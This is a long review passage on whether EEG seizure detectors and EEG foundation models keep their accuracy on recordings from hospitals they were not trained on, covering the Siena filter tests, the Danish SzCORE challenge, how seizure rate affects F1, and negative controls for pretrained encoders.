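Adding a filter that kept only 0.5 to 40 Hz raised EventNet's F1 on Siena from 0.46 to 0.61 and reduced false alarms by 41 percent. On Temple, where its developers had trained it, the same filter changed F1 by only −0.01. The Siena recordings evidently contained something outside that range that made EventNet less accurate, so part of its poor performance there came from the recording rather than from the patients or their seizures.

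The other settings suggest that slow waves were mainly responsible. A 50 Hz notch filter, which removes Italian mains hum, raised F1 only to 0.50. Resampling to remove frequencies above 25 Hz also gave 0.50. A filter that kept 0.5 to 25 Hz, and so also removed the slow waves below 0.5 Hz, gave 0.60. But Siena has only 47 seizures, and the interval for the gain from the 0.5–40 Hz filter runs from 0.01 to 0.31, so the true gain could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

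A hospital could add such a filter without retraining the detector, but would first have to check the result on its own recordings. On the same Siena data, the 0.5–40 Hz filter lowered EEGNet's F1 by 0.08.

### What simulated changes leave out

Mohammadi and Zarei chose the strength of each change from general knowledge of EEG, not from measurements of faulty recordings. Their contact noise affected every channel throughout the recording, whereas in a hospital one or two electrodes may fail for part of the night. The sensitivity of 0.06 therefore comes from a severe test, and the experiment did not measure how often patients' recordings are that bad.

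The resampling test returned every recording to 256 samples a second before the detector received it, so it measured the effect of losing high frequencies but not the effect of reading a file at the wrong rate. The simulated hum was always at 60 Hz, the frequency that SeizureTransformer's fixed notch filter removes. That filter would leave the 50 Hz hum in European recordings, but the researchers could not test the model on the Siena recordings because its developers had trained it on them.

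Each test changed one aspect of the recording, except the test of hum with a notch filter, which changed two. A new hospital may have a different amplifier, different filters and poorer electrode contact at once, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate losses. For example, more slow noise makes the rescaled EEG smaller, while a stronger high-pass filter makes it larger, so the two effects could partly cancel.

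## Seizure detectors tested at hospitals they had not seen, 2020 to 2026

For years, researchers tested most seizure detectors on patients from the same collection that supplied the training data. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that listed 89 studies using a collection from Bonn and 20 using CHB-MIT, the recordings from Children's Hospital Boston. The reviewers could not rank the detectors because the studies used different data, test methods and scoring rules.

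Seizure detectors could score close to perfectly on CHB-MIT. In *Cross-site Epileptic Seizure Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Currey, Hsu and colleagues tested whether such scores would hold elsewhere. They believed they were the first to show that a detector could work at a second hospital. They trained three small convolutional networks on CHB-MIT. One took the raw signal, one a spectrogram (a picture of how strong each frequency is), and the third both. For comparison, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees.

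The test set came from the University of Wisconsin and contained 53 recordings of 12 children, 9.8 hours in all. The researchers converted them to the bipolar montage used in CHB-MIT and applied the same filters to both sets. Both hospitals recorded 256 samples a second, so neither the channel layout nor the sampling rate could explain a difference in performance between the two sets. The table gives the AUROC for classifying each second of EEG as seizure or background.

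| Model | Trained and tested in Boston | Trained in Boston, tested in Wisconsin | Trained and tested in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, raw signal | 0.989 | 0.850 | 0.884 |
| Network, spectrogram | 0.998 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Network, both | 0.998 | 0.841 | 0.867 |
| Random forest, spectrogram | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Random forest, frequency bands | 0.893 | 0.782 | 0.847 |

The three networks scored about 0.14 to 0.16 lower in Wisconsin than in Boston. But networks trained in Wisconsin did only slightly better there, so the Wisconsin recordings were probably harder to classify. Every Wisconsin file contains a seizure and the average file lasts 11 minutes, so much of the background comes from just before or after one. CHB-MIT has hundreds of hours of ordinary background, which is easier to tell apart from a seizure. The comparison with Wisconsin-trained networks isn't conclusive,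 because they had less than ten hours of training data.

The networks did much better than the random forests in Boston, but in Wisconsin the spectrogram forest had the highest AUROC of all the models from Boston. A developer who chose between them on CHB-MIT alone would have picked a network.

Currey and colleagues reset the alarm thresholds using the Wisconsin data, so only the AUROC describes unchanged models. With the new threshold, the raw-signal network detected 89 percent of seizures but raised 8.1 false alarms an hour, or about 195 a day.

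### Twenty-eight detectors at one Danish hospital

The group that developed the SzCORE scoring rules organised a much larger test for a conference in March 2025. Nineteen teams submitted 30 trained detectors, packaged so that the organisers could run them without showing the developers the test recordings. Two failed to run, and the other 28 were versions of 20 different methods.

The test recordings came from the Filadelfia Danish Epilepsy Centre in Dianalund. They total 4,360 hours, recorded between 2018 and 2020 from 65 patients aged 5 to 66, eight of them children. Every patient had at least one seizure visible in the EEG. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently, settled disagreements by discussion and identified 398 seizures in all. The organisers counted whole seizures under the SzCORE rules, calculated scores for each patient and averaged them.

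Before the test, they converted every recording to the common SzCORE format of 19 electrodes, which also suits bipolar detectors, so channel layout cannot explain the whole gap between the developers' results and those in Denmark. The amplifier is also unlikely to be the main cause for most entries. Filadelfia used a NicoletOne, the make used for most of the Temple University Hospital recordings, and 15 of the 20 methods had trained on Temple data. But other recording conditions differed, including the mains frequency and the portable equipment that let the Danish patients move around.

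The table gives the version of each method with the highest F1. "Temple" means the subset of the collection with marked seizures.

| Method | Training data | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms per day | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | Temple, Siena | 37% | 29% | 1 | 0.32 |
| Van Gogh Detect | Temple, CHB-MIT | 39% | 25% | 3 | 0.30 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | Temple, Siena | 58% | 21% | 14 | 0.30 |
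| S4Seizure | Temple | 30% | 25% | 2 | 0.27 |
| HySEIZa | Temple | 60% | 15% | 13 | 0.24 |
| zhu-transformer | Temple | 46% | 12% | 24 | 0.19 |
| EventNet | Temple | 60% | 8% | 20 | 0.14 |
| SeizUnet | Temple, SeizeIT2 (wearable EEG) | 16% | 9% | 4 | 0.11 |
| Channel-adaptive | Temple, Siena, CHB-MIT | 6% | 8% | 1 | 0.07 |
| Gradient Boost | Temple, Siena | 15% | 4% | 6 | 0.07 |
| DynaSD | CHB-MIT, HUP (electrodes inside the skull) | 55% | 3% | 37 | 0.06 |
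| Random Forest | CHB-MIT | 5% | 4% | 1 | 0.05 |
| SD2025 | Temple, full Temple collection, Siena | 70% | 3% | 86 | 0.05 |
| bRAWlstar | Temple | 49% | 3% | 46 | 0.05 |
| Band Powers | Siena | 37% | 2% | 50 | 0.04 |
| SeizFormer | Temple | 77% | 2% | 83 | 0.04 |
| NE Illusion 1 | Temple | 69% | 1% | 158 | 0.03 |
| ConvNet | CHB-MIT | 75% | 1% | 163 | 0.03 |
| STORM | Temple, full Temple collection | 99% | 1% | 290 | 0.02 |
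| EEGWaveNet | CHB-MIT | 92% | 1% | 237 | 0.02 |

None of the five methods trained without Temple data scored above 0.06. The training data may well explain this, because Temple has far more patients and more varied recordings than the other public collections. But several methods trained on Temple scored just as badly, and no team entered the same method trained both with and without Temple data.

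The ranking also depended on how the organisers summarised the results. SeizureTransformer had the highest F1, but when the organisers ranked the detectors for each patient and averaged the ranks, HySEIZa came first and SeizureTransformer ninth. SeizureTransformer tended to do either very well or very badly on a patient. For 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five highest-scoring entries detected any seizures correctly.

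The detectors mostly made different mistakes. For 91 percent of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors flagged the same moment, which suggests that few artefacts in the Danish recordings set off every detector. The seizures that most detectors missed had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that most detected. Some low scores may also be due to missing output files, which the organisers counted as predictions of no seizures.

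### Why the winning score fell from 0.43 to 0.32

SeizureTransformer's F1 was 0.43 in the first version of the study, a preprint from May 2025, and 0.32 in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Sensitivity and the number of false alarms are the same in both versions, so the detector's output had not changed. The organisers must have calculated precision or averaged the scores differently.

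The later version states a rule, missing from the first, for patients for whom a detector raises no alarms. Precision for such a patient is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and the organisers now count it as zero. If a detector raises alarms for two of three patients, and half of each patient's alarms are correct, its average precision is 50 percent with the third patient left out and 33 percent with that patient counted as zero.

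Dan and colleagues do not explain the lower score, but results from another dataset suggest that this rule is the reason. *LookAroundNet* (Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, January 2026) reproduced the SzCORE results for SeizeIT1, which was recorded in Leuven. SeizureTransformer had an F1 of 0.455 with 0.9 false alarms a day, and EventNet had an F1 of 0.221 with 19.6. In the ICML version, the F1 scores on SeizeIT1 are 0.36 for SeizureTransformer and 0.22 for EventNet. The rule affects only detectors that raise no alarms for some patients. That is plausible for SeizureTransformer but unlikely for EventNet, which raised about 20 false alarms a day.

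Every Danish patient had a seizure, so a detector that raised no alarm for a patient missed at least one, and a low score for that patient is reasonable. The change matters more for comparisons with other systems. Dan and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.44 for a commercial program, Encevis 1.7, on a similar dataset with slightly more lenient scoring. SeizureTransformer nearly matched that at 0.43 but is well below it at 0.32. Results from the 2020 Neureka challenge better support their conclusion that the best entry surpassed earlier systems. The leading detector there had a sensitivity of 12 percent at 1.44 false alarms a day, although the data and scoring differed.

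### What the developers had reported

Most teams had also reported an F1 from their own tests, often on held-out patients from a training dataset.

| Method | F1 reported by its developers | F1 in Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 0.80–0.90 | 0.03 |
| NE Illusion 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Random Forest | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Channel-adaptive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| STORM | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Gradient Boost | 0.72 | 0.07 |
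| S4Seizure | 0.62–0.70 | 0.27 |
| SeizFormer | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| EventNet | 0.22–0.52 | 0.14 |
| zhu-transformer | 0.11–0.51 | 0.19 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.02–0.31 | 0.02 |

The last three teams gave wide ranges, probably because they had tested on several datasets. Two of those ranges include the Danish result and the third comes close. Most of the single figures were far too high.

These gaps reflect more than the change of hospital. The teams chose their own test sets and may have scored them by different rules. Trained undergraduates labeled the seizures in the Temple collection, according to Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, while specialists labeled the Danish ones using video as well as EEG. Seizures were also much rarer in the Danish recordings, which by itself lowers F1.

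### The same detector where seizures are rarer

F1 depends on precision, which falls when the condition is rarer, as it did for the sepsis models. Let r be the number of seizures per day of recording, s the sensitivity and f the number of false alarms per day. The detector then finds sr seizures and misses r(1 − s), so

F1 = 2sr ÷ [r(1 + s) + f]

If s and f stay the same while r falls, F1 must fall too. Mohammadi and Zarei provide the figures needed to test this, because they ran four detectors on unaltered recordings before simulating any faults. The Temple test set has 340 seizures in 128 hours, or about 64 per day of recording, because its makers selected recordings with seizures. Siena has 47 in 141 hours, or 8 per day.

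On Temple, EventNet detected 64 percent of seizures and raised 11.3 false alarms a day, which gives an F1 of 0.71. With the same sensitivity and false alarms at Siena's seizure rate, the formula gives

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 8 ÷ [8 × 1.64 + 11.3] = 0.42

Its actual F1 on Siena was 0.46, so the fall from 0.71 is no larger than the difference in seizure rate alone would produce. The last column below gives the same calculation for the other detectors tested on more than one collection, using each detector's sensitivity and false alarms on Temple.

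| Detector | Test recordings | Seizures per day | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | Actual F1 | F1 expected from the seizure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet | Temple | 64 | 0.64 | 11.3 | 0.71 | – |
| EventNet | Siena | 8 | 0.55 | 7.0 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| EEGNet | Temple | 64 | 0.58 | 28.0 | 0.57 | – |
| EEGNet | Siena | 8 | 0.66 | 7.3 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| EEGNet | CHB-MIT | 5 | 0.76 | 73.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
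| EEGWaveNet | Temple | 64 | 0.47 | 74.3 | 0.36 | – |
| EEGWaveNet | Siena | 8 | 0.77 | 139.6 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Mohammadi and Zarei trained EEGNet themselves on Temple recordings. Its F1 was slightly lower on Siena than on Temple, but it performed better there, detecting a larger share of the seizures and raising about a quarter as many false alarms. The Siena patients stayed in bed as much as possible, which probably made their recordings cleaner. On CHB-MIT, EEGNet raised 74 false alarms a day, up from 28 on Temple, although its sensitivity was also higher.

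A detector can match its expected F1 even if the new recordings made it less accurate. The earlier filter test showed that something in the Siena recordings reduced EventNet's accuracy, and easier patients may have offset this loss. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 0.81 for EventNet's sensitivity on Siena.

The size of the drop also depends on how researchers average the scores. Mohammadi and Zarei pool the seizures of all patients, which gives more weight to patients with many seizures. Using SzCORE and averaging over patients, Sverrisson and Guðmundsson report that EventNet scores 0.59 on Temple and 0.52 on Siena. That is a drop of 0.07, compared with 0.25 when the seizures are pooled.

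The formula also helps explain EventNet's F1 score on the Danish data, which had only 2.2 seizures per day. At that rate, the sensitivity and false alarm rate EventNet had on Temple would give an F1 of about 0.19, and it scored 0.14. Its sensitivity was similar on both datasets, but it raised 20 false alarms a day on the Danish data, compared with 11 on Temple. The comparison is rough because the Danish scores are averages over patients.

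SeizureTransformer detected fewer seizures in Denmark than on Temple (37 percent, down from 57) but also raised fewer false alarms (1.3 a day, down from 16.7). Its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.32, but with the same detection and false-alarm rates as on Temple, its F1 in Denmark would have been only 0.12. The change was much like the effect of raising its alarm threshold. The challenge collected only final yes-or-no decisions, so the results don't show how many seizures it would have detected in Denmark with a lower threshold.

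*Computationally Efficient and Generalizable Machine Learning Algorithms for Seizure Detection from EEG* reports a similar fall for another detector trained on Temple, from a median F1 of 0.89 there to 0.53 on Siena. If its sensitivity and precision were both about 0.89 on Temple, Siena's lower seizure rate alone would reduce F1 to roughly 0.64. The remaining drop of about 0.11 would need another explanation.

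To reduce the problem, researchers can report sensitivity and false alarms per day separately, or compare how several detectors rank on different collections. Dan and colleagues compared rankings of the challenge entries whose code was public, leaving out detectors trained on the collection being compared. The ranking on SeizeIT1, which contains long continuous recordings like the Danish ones, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking in Denmark. The correlation was 0.73 for Siena and 0.54 for Temple. A developer choosing a detector for long-term monitoring would therefore have learned more from SeizeIT1 than from the much larger Temple collection, though each comparison included only 13 or 14 detectors.

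### Transfer between CHB-MIT, Temple and Siena

Two studies seem to show that detectors transfer well. In one of them, *PySeizure*, Chybowski, Abdullateef and colleagues (2025) built a system that standardises recordings from different hospitals, applies seven models to each second of EEG and averages their outputs. They trained it on either CHB-MIT or Temple and tested it on both. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, no patient appeared in both. They describe the results as strong generalisation.

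| Trained on | AUROC on CHB-MIT | AUROC on Temple |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 0.904 | 0.615 |
| Temple | 0.644 | 0.864 |

These results are better evidence of a loss in performance than most of the falls in F1, because a lower seizure rate does not by itself change AUROC. On the Temple recordings, the system trained on Temple scored 0.364 above chance, and the one trained on CHB-MIT scored 0.115 above chance, less than a third as much. For transfer from Temple to CHB-MIT, the study's summary gives an AUROC of 0.762, while its detailed results give 0.644 for the averaged models. Both are well below 0.904.

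No model avoided the problem. The model that scored best within Temple, which combines a convolutional network with a memory for earlier parts of the signal, fell from 0.859 to 0.566 on CHB-MIT. Logistic regression fell less, from 0.713 to 0.661, but its score within Temple was already lower. Chybowski and colleagues found that smoothing the outputs over time improved results both within and between datasets. The study does not separate the effects of recording conditions from the effects of differences between the patients, who were mostly children in CHB-MIT and of all ages at Temple.

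*Evolved Spiking Neural Networks for EEG Seizure Detection* (Aksoy, November 2026) offers stronger evidence that a detector developed elsewhere can be useful. The study used very small networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. A program produced them by repeatedly altering networks and keeping the better ones. One type had simple units, and the other added a slow current modelled on the effect of calcium in nerve cells.

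Aksoy tested whether the networks could tell short records with a seizure from records without one. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients averaged over 20 runs, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification. Each cell lists the simple networks first and the calcium networks second.

| Test patients | Trained on CHB-MIT | Trained on Siena |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, 10 patients | 0.592 / 0.726 | – |
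| Siena, first group of 5 | 0.261 / 0.336 | 0.238 / 0.297 |
| Siena, second group of 7 | 0.533 / 0.561 | 0.376 / 0.472 |

The networks trained on CHB-MIT did worse on Siena than on CHB-MIT, but at least as well on Siena as networks trained on other Siena patients. If Aksoy had tested only the CHB-MIT networks, the drop in performance would have looked like a failure to transfer. The Siena-trained networks show that the Siena records were difficult even for networks trained on patients from the same hospital.

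CHB-MIT had the advantage of supplying ten training patients, while Siena supplied seven for the first test group and five for the second. A larger Siena training set might have given better results. The gap in the first group is small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the networks trained on children in Boston worked about as well on Italian adults as those trained on Siena, after Aksoy converted both collections to the same channels and sampling rate and rescaled each patient's signal.

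### Adding collections to the training data

Training on several collections might help if no single one is varied enough. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson tested this with LookAroundNet, a detector that classifies 16 seconds of EEG at a time and also uses the 32 seconds before and after. They trained it on Temple alone and on Temple combined with one other collection.

| Added to Temple | Patients | Seizures | Effect |
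|---|---|---|---|
| Siena | 14 | 47 | More seizures detected, but many more false alarms |
| SeizeIT1 | 42 | 182 | Slightly better on Temple and Kvikna, more false alarms on Siena |
| Kvikna | 254 | 1,099 | Best results overall on all four test sets |

Kvikna is a private collection of home recordings from an Icelandic company, whose sister company employed Sverrisson during part of the study. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson think Siena and SeizeIT1 helped so little because they added little data to the Temple training set, which had 579 patients and 2,421 seizures. Kvikna was larger, and its recordings were also of a different kind because people moved around at home while wearing the electrodes. The experiment does not show whether the size or the kind of recording mattered more. Testing that would require a Kvikna sample as small as Siena.

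As with chest X-rays, adding a new source can introduce a shortcut. Only 208 of the 579 Temple patients had seizures, whereas every patient in the other three collections did. A network could therefore learn to predict seizures whenever a recording did not appear to come from Temple, which would cause false alarms on outside recordings. The developers limited this risk by sampling equally from seizure and non-seizure segments for each patient who had both. Adding Kvikna should have created the same link between source and seizures, but it helped, so a shortcut is unlikely to be the main reason for the mixed results.

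The next table gives the F1 of the detector trained on Temple and Kvikna, and of an ensemble that averages three versions with different surrounding context.

| Test recordings | Same source as training data? | F1, single detector | F1, ensemble | False alarms per day, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | Yes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3.4 |
| Kvikna | Yes | 0.22 | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| Siena | No | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
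| SeizeIT1 | No | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.4 |

The detector scored lowest on Kvikna, although more than 250 Kvikna patients were in its training set. Kvikna had about four seizures a day and SeizeIT1 only one, so seizure rate does not explain the low score. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson found that a few recordings with loose electrodes and other interference caused a large share of the false alarms. Some of the others were real seizures that the experts had missed.

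## EEG models pretrained on many datasets, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025, several groups released EEG foundation models pretrained on thousands of hours of recordings. Their developers hoped that a network trained on recordings from enough amplifiers, montages and patients would learn features of brain activity that do not depend on the recording setup. A hospital could then use them with whatever electrodes it had. *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as features that stay the same whatever the channels and the task.

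Developers usually pretrain these networks without diagnoses, as they do with pathology foundation models. They hide parts of each recording and train the network to fill them in. This task may not produce the features they want, because a network that recognises the reference, the filters and the mains hum should predict the missing signal better than one that ignores them.

The training data are also less varied than one might expect from the number of hours. Zare (2026) reports in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* that the Temple collection supplied 44 percent of the data for REVE, the largest model discussed here, and all of the data for CBraMod.

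### How the models identify electrodes

A model that accepts recordings from many hospitals needs a way to identify each channel. *NOMAD-EEG* (Helwan, Henni and Abou-Abbas, 2026) compares how existing models do this.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining data | How it identifies a channel | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 5.8 million | 2,500 hours | A learned code for each electrode name | Cannot represent names outside its list |
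| BIOT | 3.2 million | Six EEG datasets | A learned code for each input slot | At most 18 channels, in a fixed order |
| CBraMod | 4.9 million | More than 9,000 hours | A convolution along the list of channels | Any number of channels, but their order affects the result |
| REVE | 69.4 million | More than 60,000 hours from 92 datasets | The electrode's three-dimensional position | Needs a position for every channel |

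REVE can accept any set of electrodes in any order. But an electrode's position does not specify its reference, which also affects the signal. A bipolar channel has no single position, so Helwan and colleagues place it midway between its two electrodes, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

### Pretrained features against simple ones

Zare tested these four models and a fifth, EEGMamba, which handles channels the same way CBraMod does. Each model served as a frozen encoder, converting EEG into features without any change to its weights. Zare trained a probe, a simple classifier such as logistic regression, to make the diagnosis from those features. For comparison, Zare trained other probes on simple features calculated by formula, such as the share of power in five frequency bands and the irregularity of the signal. The table gives the AUROC.

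| Task | Simple features | LaBraM | EEGMamba | CBraMod | BIOT | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or background (CHB-MIT) | 0.700 | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.793 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.806 | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.828 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.671 | 0.661 | 0.611 | 0.646 | 0.687 | 0.767 |
| Awake or asleep | 0.686 | 0.581 | 0.681 | 0.683 | – | 0.623 |
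| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (Korea) | 0.734 | 0.527 | 0.537 | 0.669 | 0.677 | 0.568 |

BIOT's high score on CHB-MIT is not evidence of transfer, because its developers included that collection in its pretraining data. Zare also tested whether the encoders could distinguish normal from abnormal Temple recordings, but all five had been pretrained on Temple data or very similar data. Fewer collections remain for independent tests as developers use more of them for pretraining.

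Zare trained and tested each probe in the table on a single dataset, so all of these are internal validations, including the one on the Korean data. They test whether pretraining produced better features than a few formulas did. They do not show how a finished diagnostic model would perform at another hospital.

### Four negative controls

A pretrained encoder can score well for reasons unrelated to its pretraining. Zare used four negative controls to check for this, though not on every model and task.

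The first control added more measures to the set of simple features, such as how closely pairs of channels vary together. In distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, this raised the simple approach's AUROC from 0.806 to 0.835, which was higher than REVE's and within 0.001 of BIOT's.

For the second control, Zare kept the network's architecture but replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. A random network still transforms the signal, and a probe can often extract useful information from its output.

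| Task | Encoder | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or background | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (Korea) | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 |

Pretraining clearly improved REVE's seizure result but made no difference to BIOT's Alzheimer's result. On the Korean data, REVE did better with random weights than with pretrained ones.

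The third control was to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, to test whether it could fit arbitrary labels. On CHB-MIT, 100 shuffles gave an average AUROC of 0.502, and none reached the probe's 0.793. The result was weaker for REVE on the two kinds of dementia. With one averaged set of features per person, the probe scored 0.670, and nine of 100 shuffles did at least as well. Passing this control does not rule out a shortcut, as the gait study of Parkinson's disease showed.

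The fourth control concerned adaptation, in which developers adjust a pretrained encoder to a particular task. Zare adapted REVE on Western recordings with either correct or scrambled diagnoses, then tested its features on the Korean data. On a two-way version of the task, the averages were 0.840 with correct diagnoses and 0.839 with scrambled ones, so correct diagnoses brought no visible benefit. However, the runs with correct diagnoses could train for up to 20 passes through the data and those with scrambled diagnoses for only 10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the diagnoses.

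### The favourable seizure result

REVE's result on CHB-MIT is the strongest evidence for pretraining. CHB-MIT is not in REVE's published list of pretraining data, and Zare tested each of the 23 patients with a probe trained on the other 22. The background segments came from the same recordings as the seizures, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the recording session. Leaving out the 30 seconds on either side of each seizure made almost no difference.

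The strongest alternative Zare tried was boosted decision trees on the larger set of simple features, which had an AUROC of 0.739. REVE's AUROC was 5.4 percentage points higher, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.4 to 11.2, so the true advantage could be substantial or nonexistent.

Two details of the experiment make the comparison harder to interpret. Zare rescaled every four-second segment to the same amplitude, which removed a useful sign of many seizures from both approaches. A simple method that used amplitude might have done better. The program also assigned positions from a standard list, in order, to CHB-MIT's bipolar channels, so for 12 of the 18 channels the position REVE received matched neither electrode. REVE might have scored higher with correct positions.

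### Dementia in a Korean hospital

The Korean data come from Chung-Ang University Hospital in Seoul and contain 1,187 recordings, of which 459 are labeled normal, 417 mild cognitive impairment and 311 dementia. None of the five encoders had this collection in its published pretraining data. Simple features reached an AUROC of 0.734, averaged over the three diagnoses, and the encoders reached 0.527 to 0.677.

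The collection has no patient identifiers, so some patients may have contributed recordings to both training and testing. Zare checked this with 172 test recordings that the hospital's researchers had marked as free of overlap. On these recordings, simple features scored 0.717 and REVE scored 0.565, so overlap does not explain why REVE did worse.

The scale of the signal might explain the frozen encoders' poor results on the Korean data. Zare rescaled the recordings for the other tasks before the encoders received them, but not for this one. The frozen REVE received its input in volts, and EEG voltages are usually some tens of millionths of a volt. The adapted versions of REVE received microvolts, so their input values were a million times larger. They scored about 0.70 on the three-way task even when adapted with scrambled diagnoses, compared with 0.57 for the frozen version. Training on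 wrong diagnoses is unlikely to have caused that improvement. The units may have contributed, as may the different probes, and Zare warns against attributing the difference to adaptation. Simple features such as relative band power do not depend on units. The Korean result is therefore good evidence that these encoders can fail in a new pipeline, but weaker evidence that their pretrained features contain little information about dementia.

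### Naming the dataset with an AUROC of 1.000

Zare also ran a dataset-identity test, using a linear probe to classify features as coming from the Korean collection or from a Western one with 88 participants, some healthy and the others with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 with every encoder, even after a standard method had reduced the features to 50 numbers. It stayed at 1.000 with 88 recordings from each collection, and fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels.

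REVE's features also perfectly separated the Western dementia collection from an American collection of Parkinson's patients and controls, so the result was not specific to Korea. Filtering the Western and Korean recordings to 0.5–40 Hz and giving every segment the same amplitude lowered REVE's AUROC only to 0.999, so mains hum and overall amplitude were not essential for telling them apart.

The test does not separate the effect of the device from other differences between the datasets. The Western recordings had gone through artefact removal and used an average reference, while the Korean ones had neither. The patients and the mix of diagnoses also differed. As with chest X-rays, the result shows that the features encode which dataset a recording came from, but not that a diagnosis depends on this information. It does contradict the hope that pretraining on many datasets would remove this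 information.

### Training on one set of electrodes and testing on another

In September 2026, Steglich and colleagues directly tested how changing the number of electrodes affects CBraMod, REVE and two other models, LUNA and SingLEM. One task was to tell whether a person's eyes were open or closed, using recordings from 100 people with 128 electrodes each. The other was to tell whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand, using recordings from 52 people with 62 electrodes each. Both tasks have a known basis in brain activity, though neither is a diagnosis.

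The researchers trained a probe on features from EEG with a given number of electrodes, then tested it without retraining on features from EEG with a different number. In the first experiment, they used the same EEG segments for training and testing, and the only change they made was to remove some electrodes. The person, amplifier and time of recording stayed the same, so any drop in performance came from the montage.

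The result depended on the readout, the step that combines the features from all electrodes into one list for the probe. The researchers tried two readouts with REVE. One averaged the electrodes' features within each of ten head regions and kept the ten averages separate. The other, REVE's own attention readout, combined all electrodes into a single summary, weighting some more than others.

An attention-weighted summary is more fragile than regional averages when an electrode is missing. As a made-up example, suppose a feature has the values 10, 2 and 0 at three electrodes, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The summary is 6.6. If the first electrode is missing, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they still add up to 1, and the summary falls to 1.5. With regional averages, a missing electrode mainly changes the average for its own region, which may still contain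 other electrodes.

In the first experiment, REVE lost very little with regional averages but more than any other combination with the attention readout, although the encoder was the same. CBraMod also lost little, while LUNA, which has a built-in readout, lost a good deal. The contrast between REVE's readouts remained when the researchers tested new people on the eyes task and new segments on the movement task. They point out that regional averaging is stable by design, so its success is not evidence that REVE's encoder is robust.

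Features can also change without harming the predictions. With the fewest electrodes, CBraMod's features had a similarity of about 0.5 to those from the full set, compared with about 0.75 for the other models (1 means the features point in the same direction). CBraMod's predictions were still among the most stable, while LUNA's got worse even though its features stayed similar. Developers therefore have to test the predictions directly.

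Helwan and colleagues similarly tested their own model, NOMAD-EEG, which learned to remove artificial noise from EEG and identifies electrodes by position. They trained a probe to detect depression from 19 electrodes, then applied it to the same test recordings with only five. The average AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.891. The result is encouraging for recordings with missing electrodes, but the test did not vary the hospital or amplifier.

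Results from NOMAD-EEG also cast some doubt on the value of more data. The model was pretrained on 147 hours of EEG from Temple, and it outperformed seven other foundation models, including REVE, at detecting seizures in the Siena recordings. A version 5.6 times larger, pretrained on 47 times more data from seven collections, was not significantly better on any benchmark. But the larger version made only about two passes through its data, compared with 74 for the smaller one, so longer training might have changed the result.

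### Depression at seven sites

Few studies have tested EEG diagnostic models at sites that contributed no data to their training. In *CRCC*, Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so for major depression. They collected recordings from seven sites, mostly with the same model of 32-channel device.

| Site | Healthy controls | Patients with depression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 92 |
| 2 | 186 | 0 |
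| 3 | 2 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 | 216 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |

Only Sites 1 and 5 had a reasonable mix of ill and healthy people, so the researchers held out each in turn and trained on the other six sites. But the training data then had the same flaw as the early covid-19 datasets. With Site 1 held out, labelling everyone at Sites 3, 4 and 6 as ill and everyone else as healthy would give a balanced accuracy of 95 percent on the training sites.

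The researchers compared their method, CRCC, with two foundation models, LaBraM and EEGPT, and with a small network given simple measures of how much the signal varied. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the two held-out sites and over recordings with eyes open and closed.

| Model | New people from the training sites | People from the held-out site |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.78 | 0.53 |
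| LaBraM | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| EEGPT | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| CRCC | 0.82 | 0.63 |

LaBraM and EEGPT did no better than chance at the held-out sites, even though most sites used the same model of device. Recordings from the same site also clustered together in EEGPT's features.

Site 1 was a misleading test because staff recorded the patients in one period and the healthy controls in another, so anything that changed in between could separate the groups. The researchers deliberately kept this site to study the problem. In the small network's features, the Site 1 patients stood apart from everyone else, and the researchers conclude that this inflated the network's accuracy there. The network's balanced accuracy was 0.57 and 0.54 at Site 1, compared with 0.53 and 0.49 at Site 5, where staff alternated between patients and controls. Any inflation was therefore small, but the example shows that a held-out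 site can contain its own confounder.

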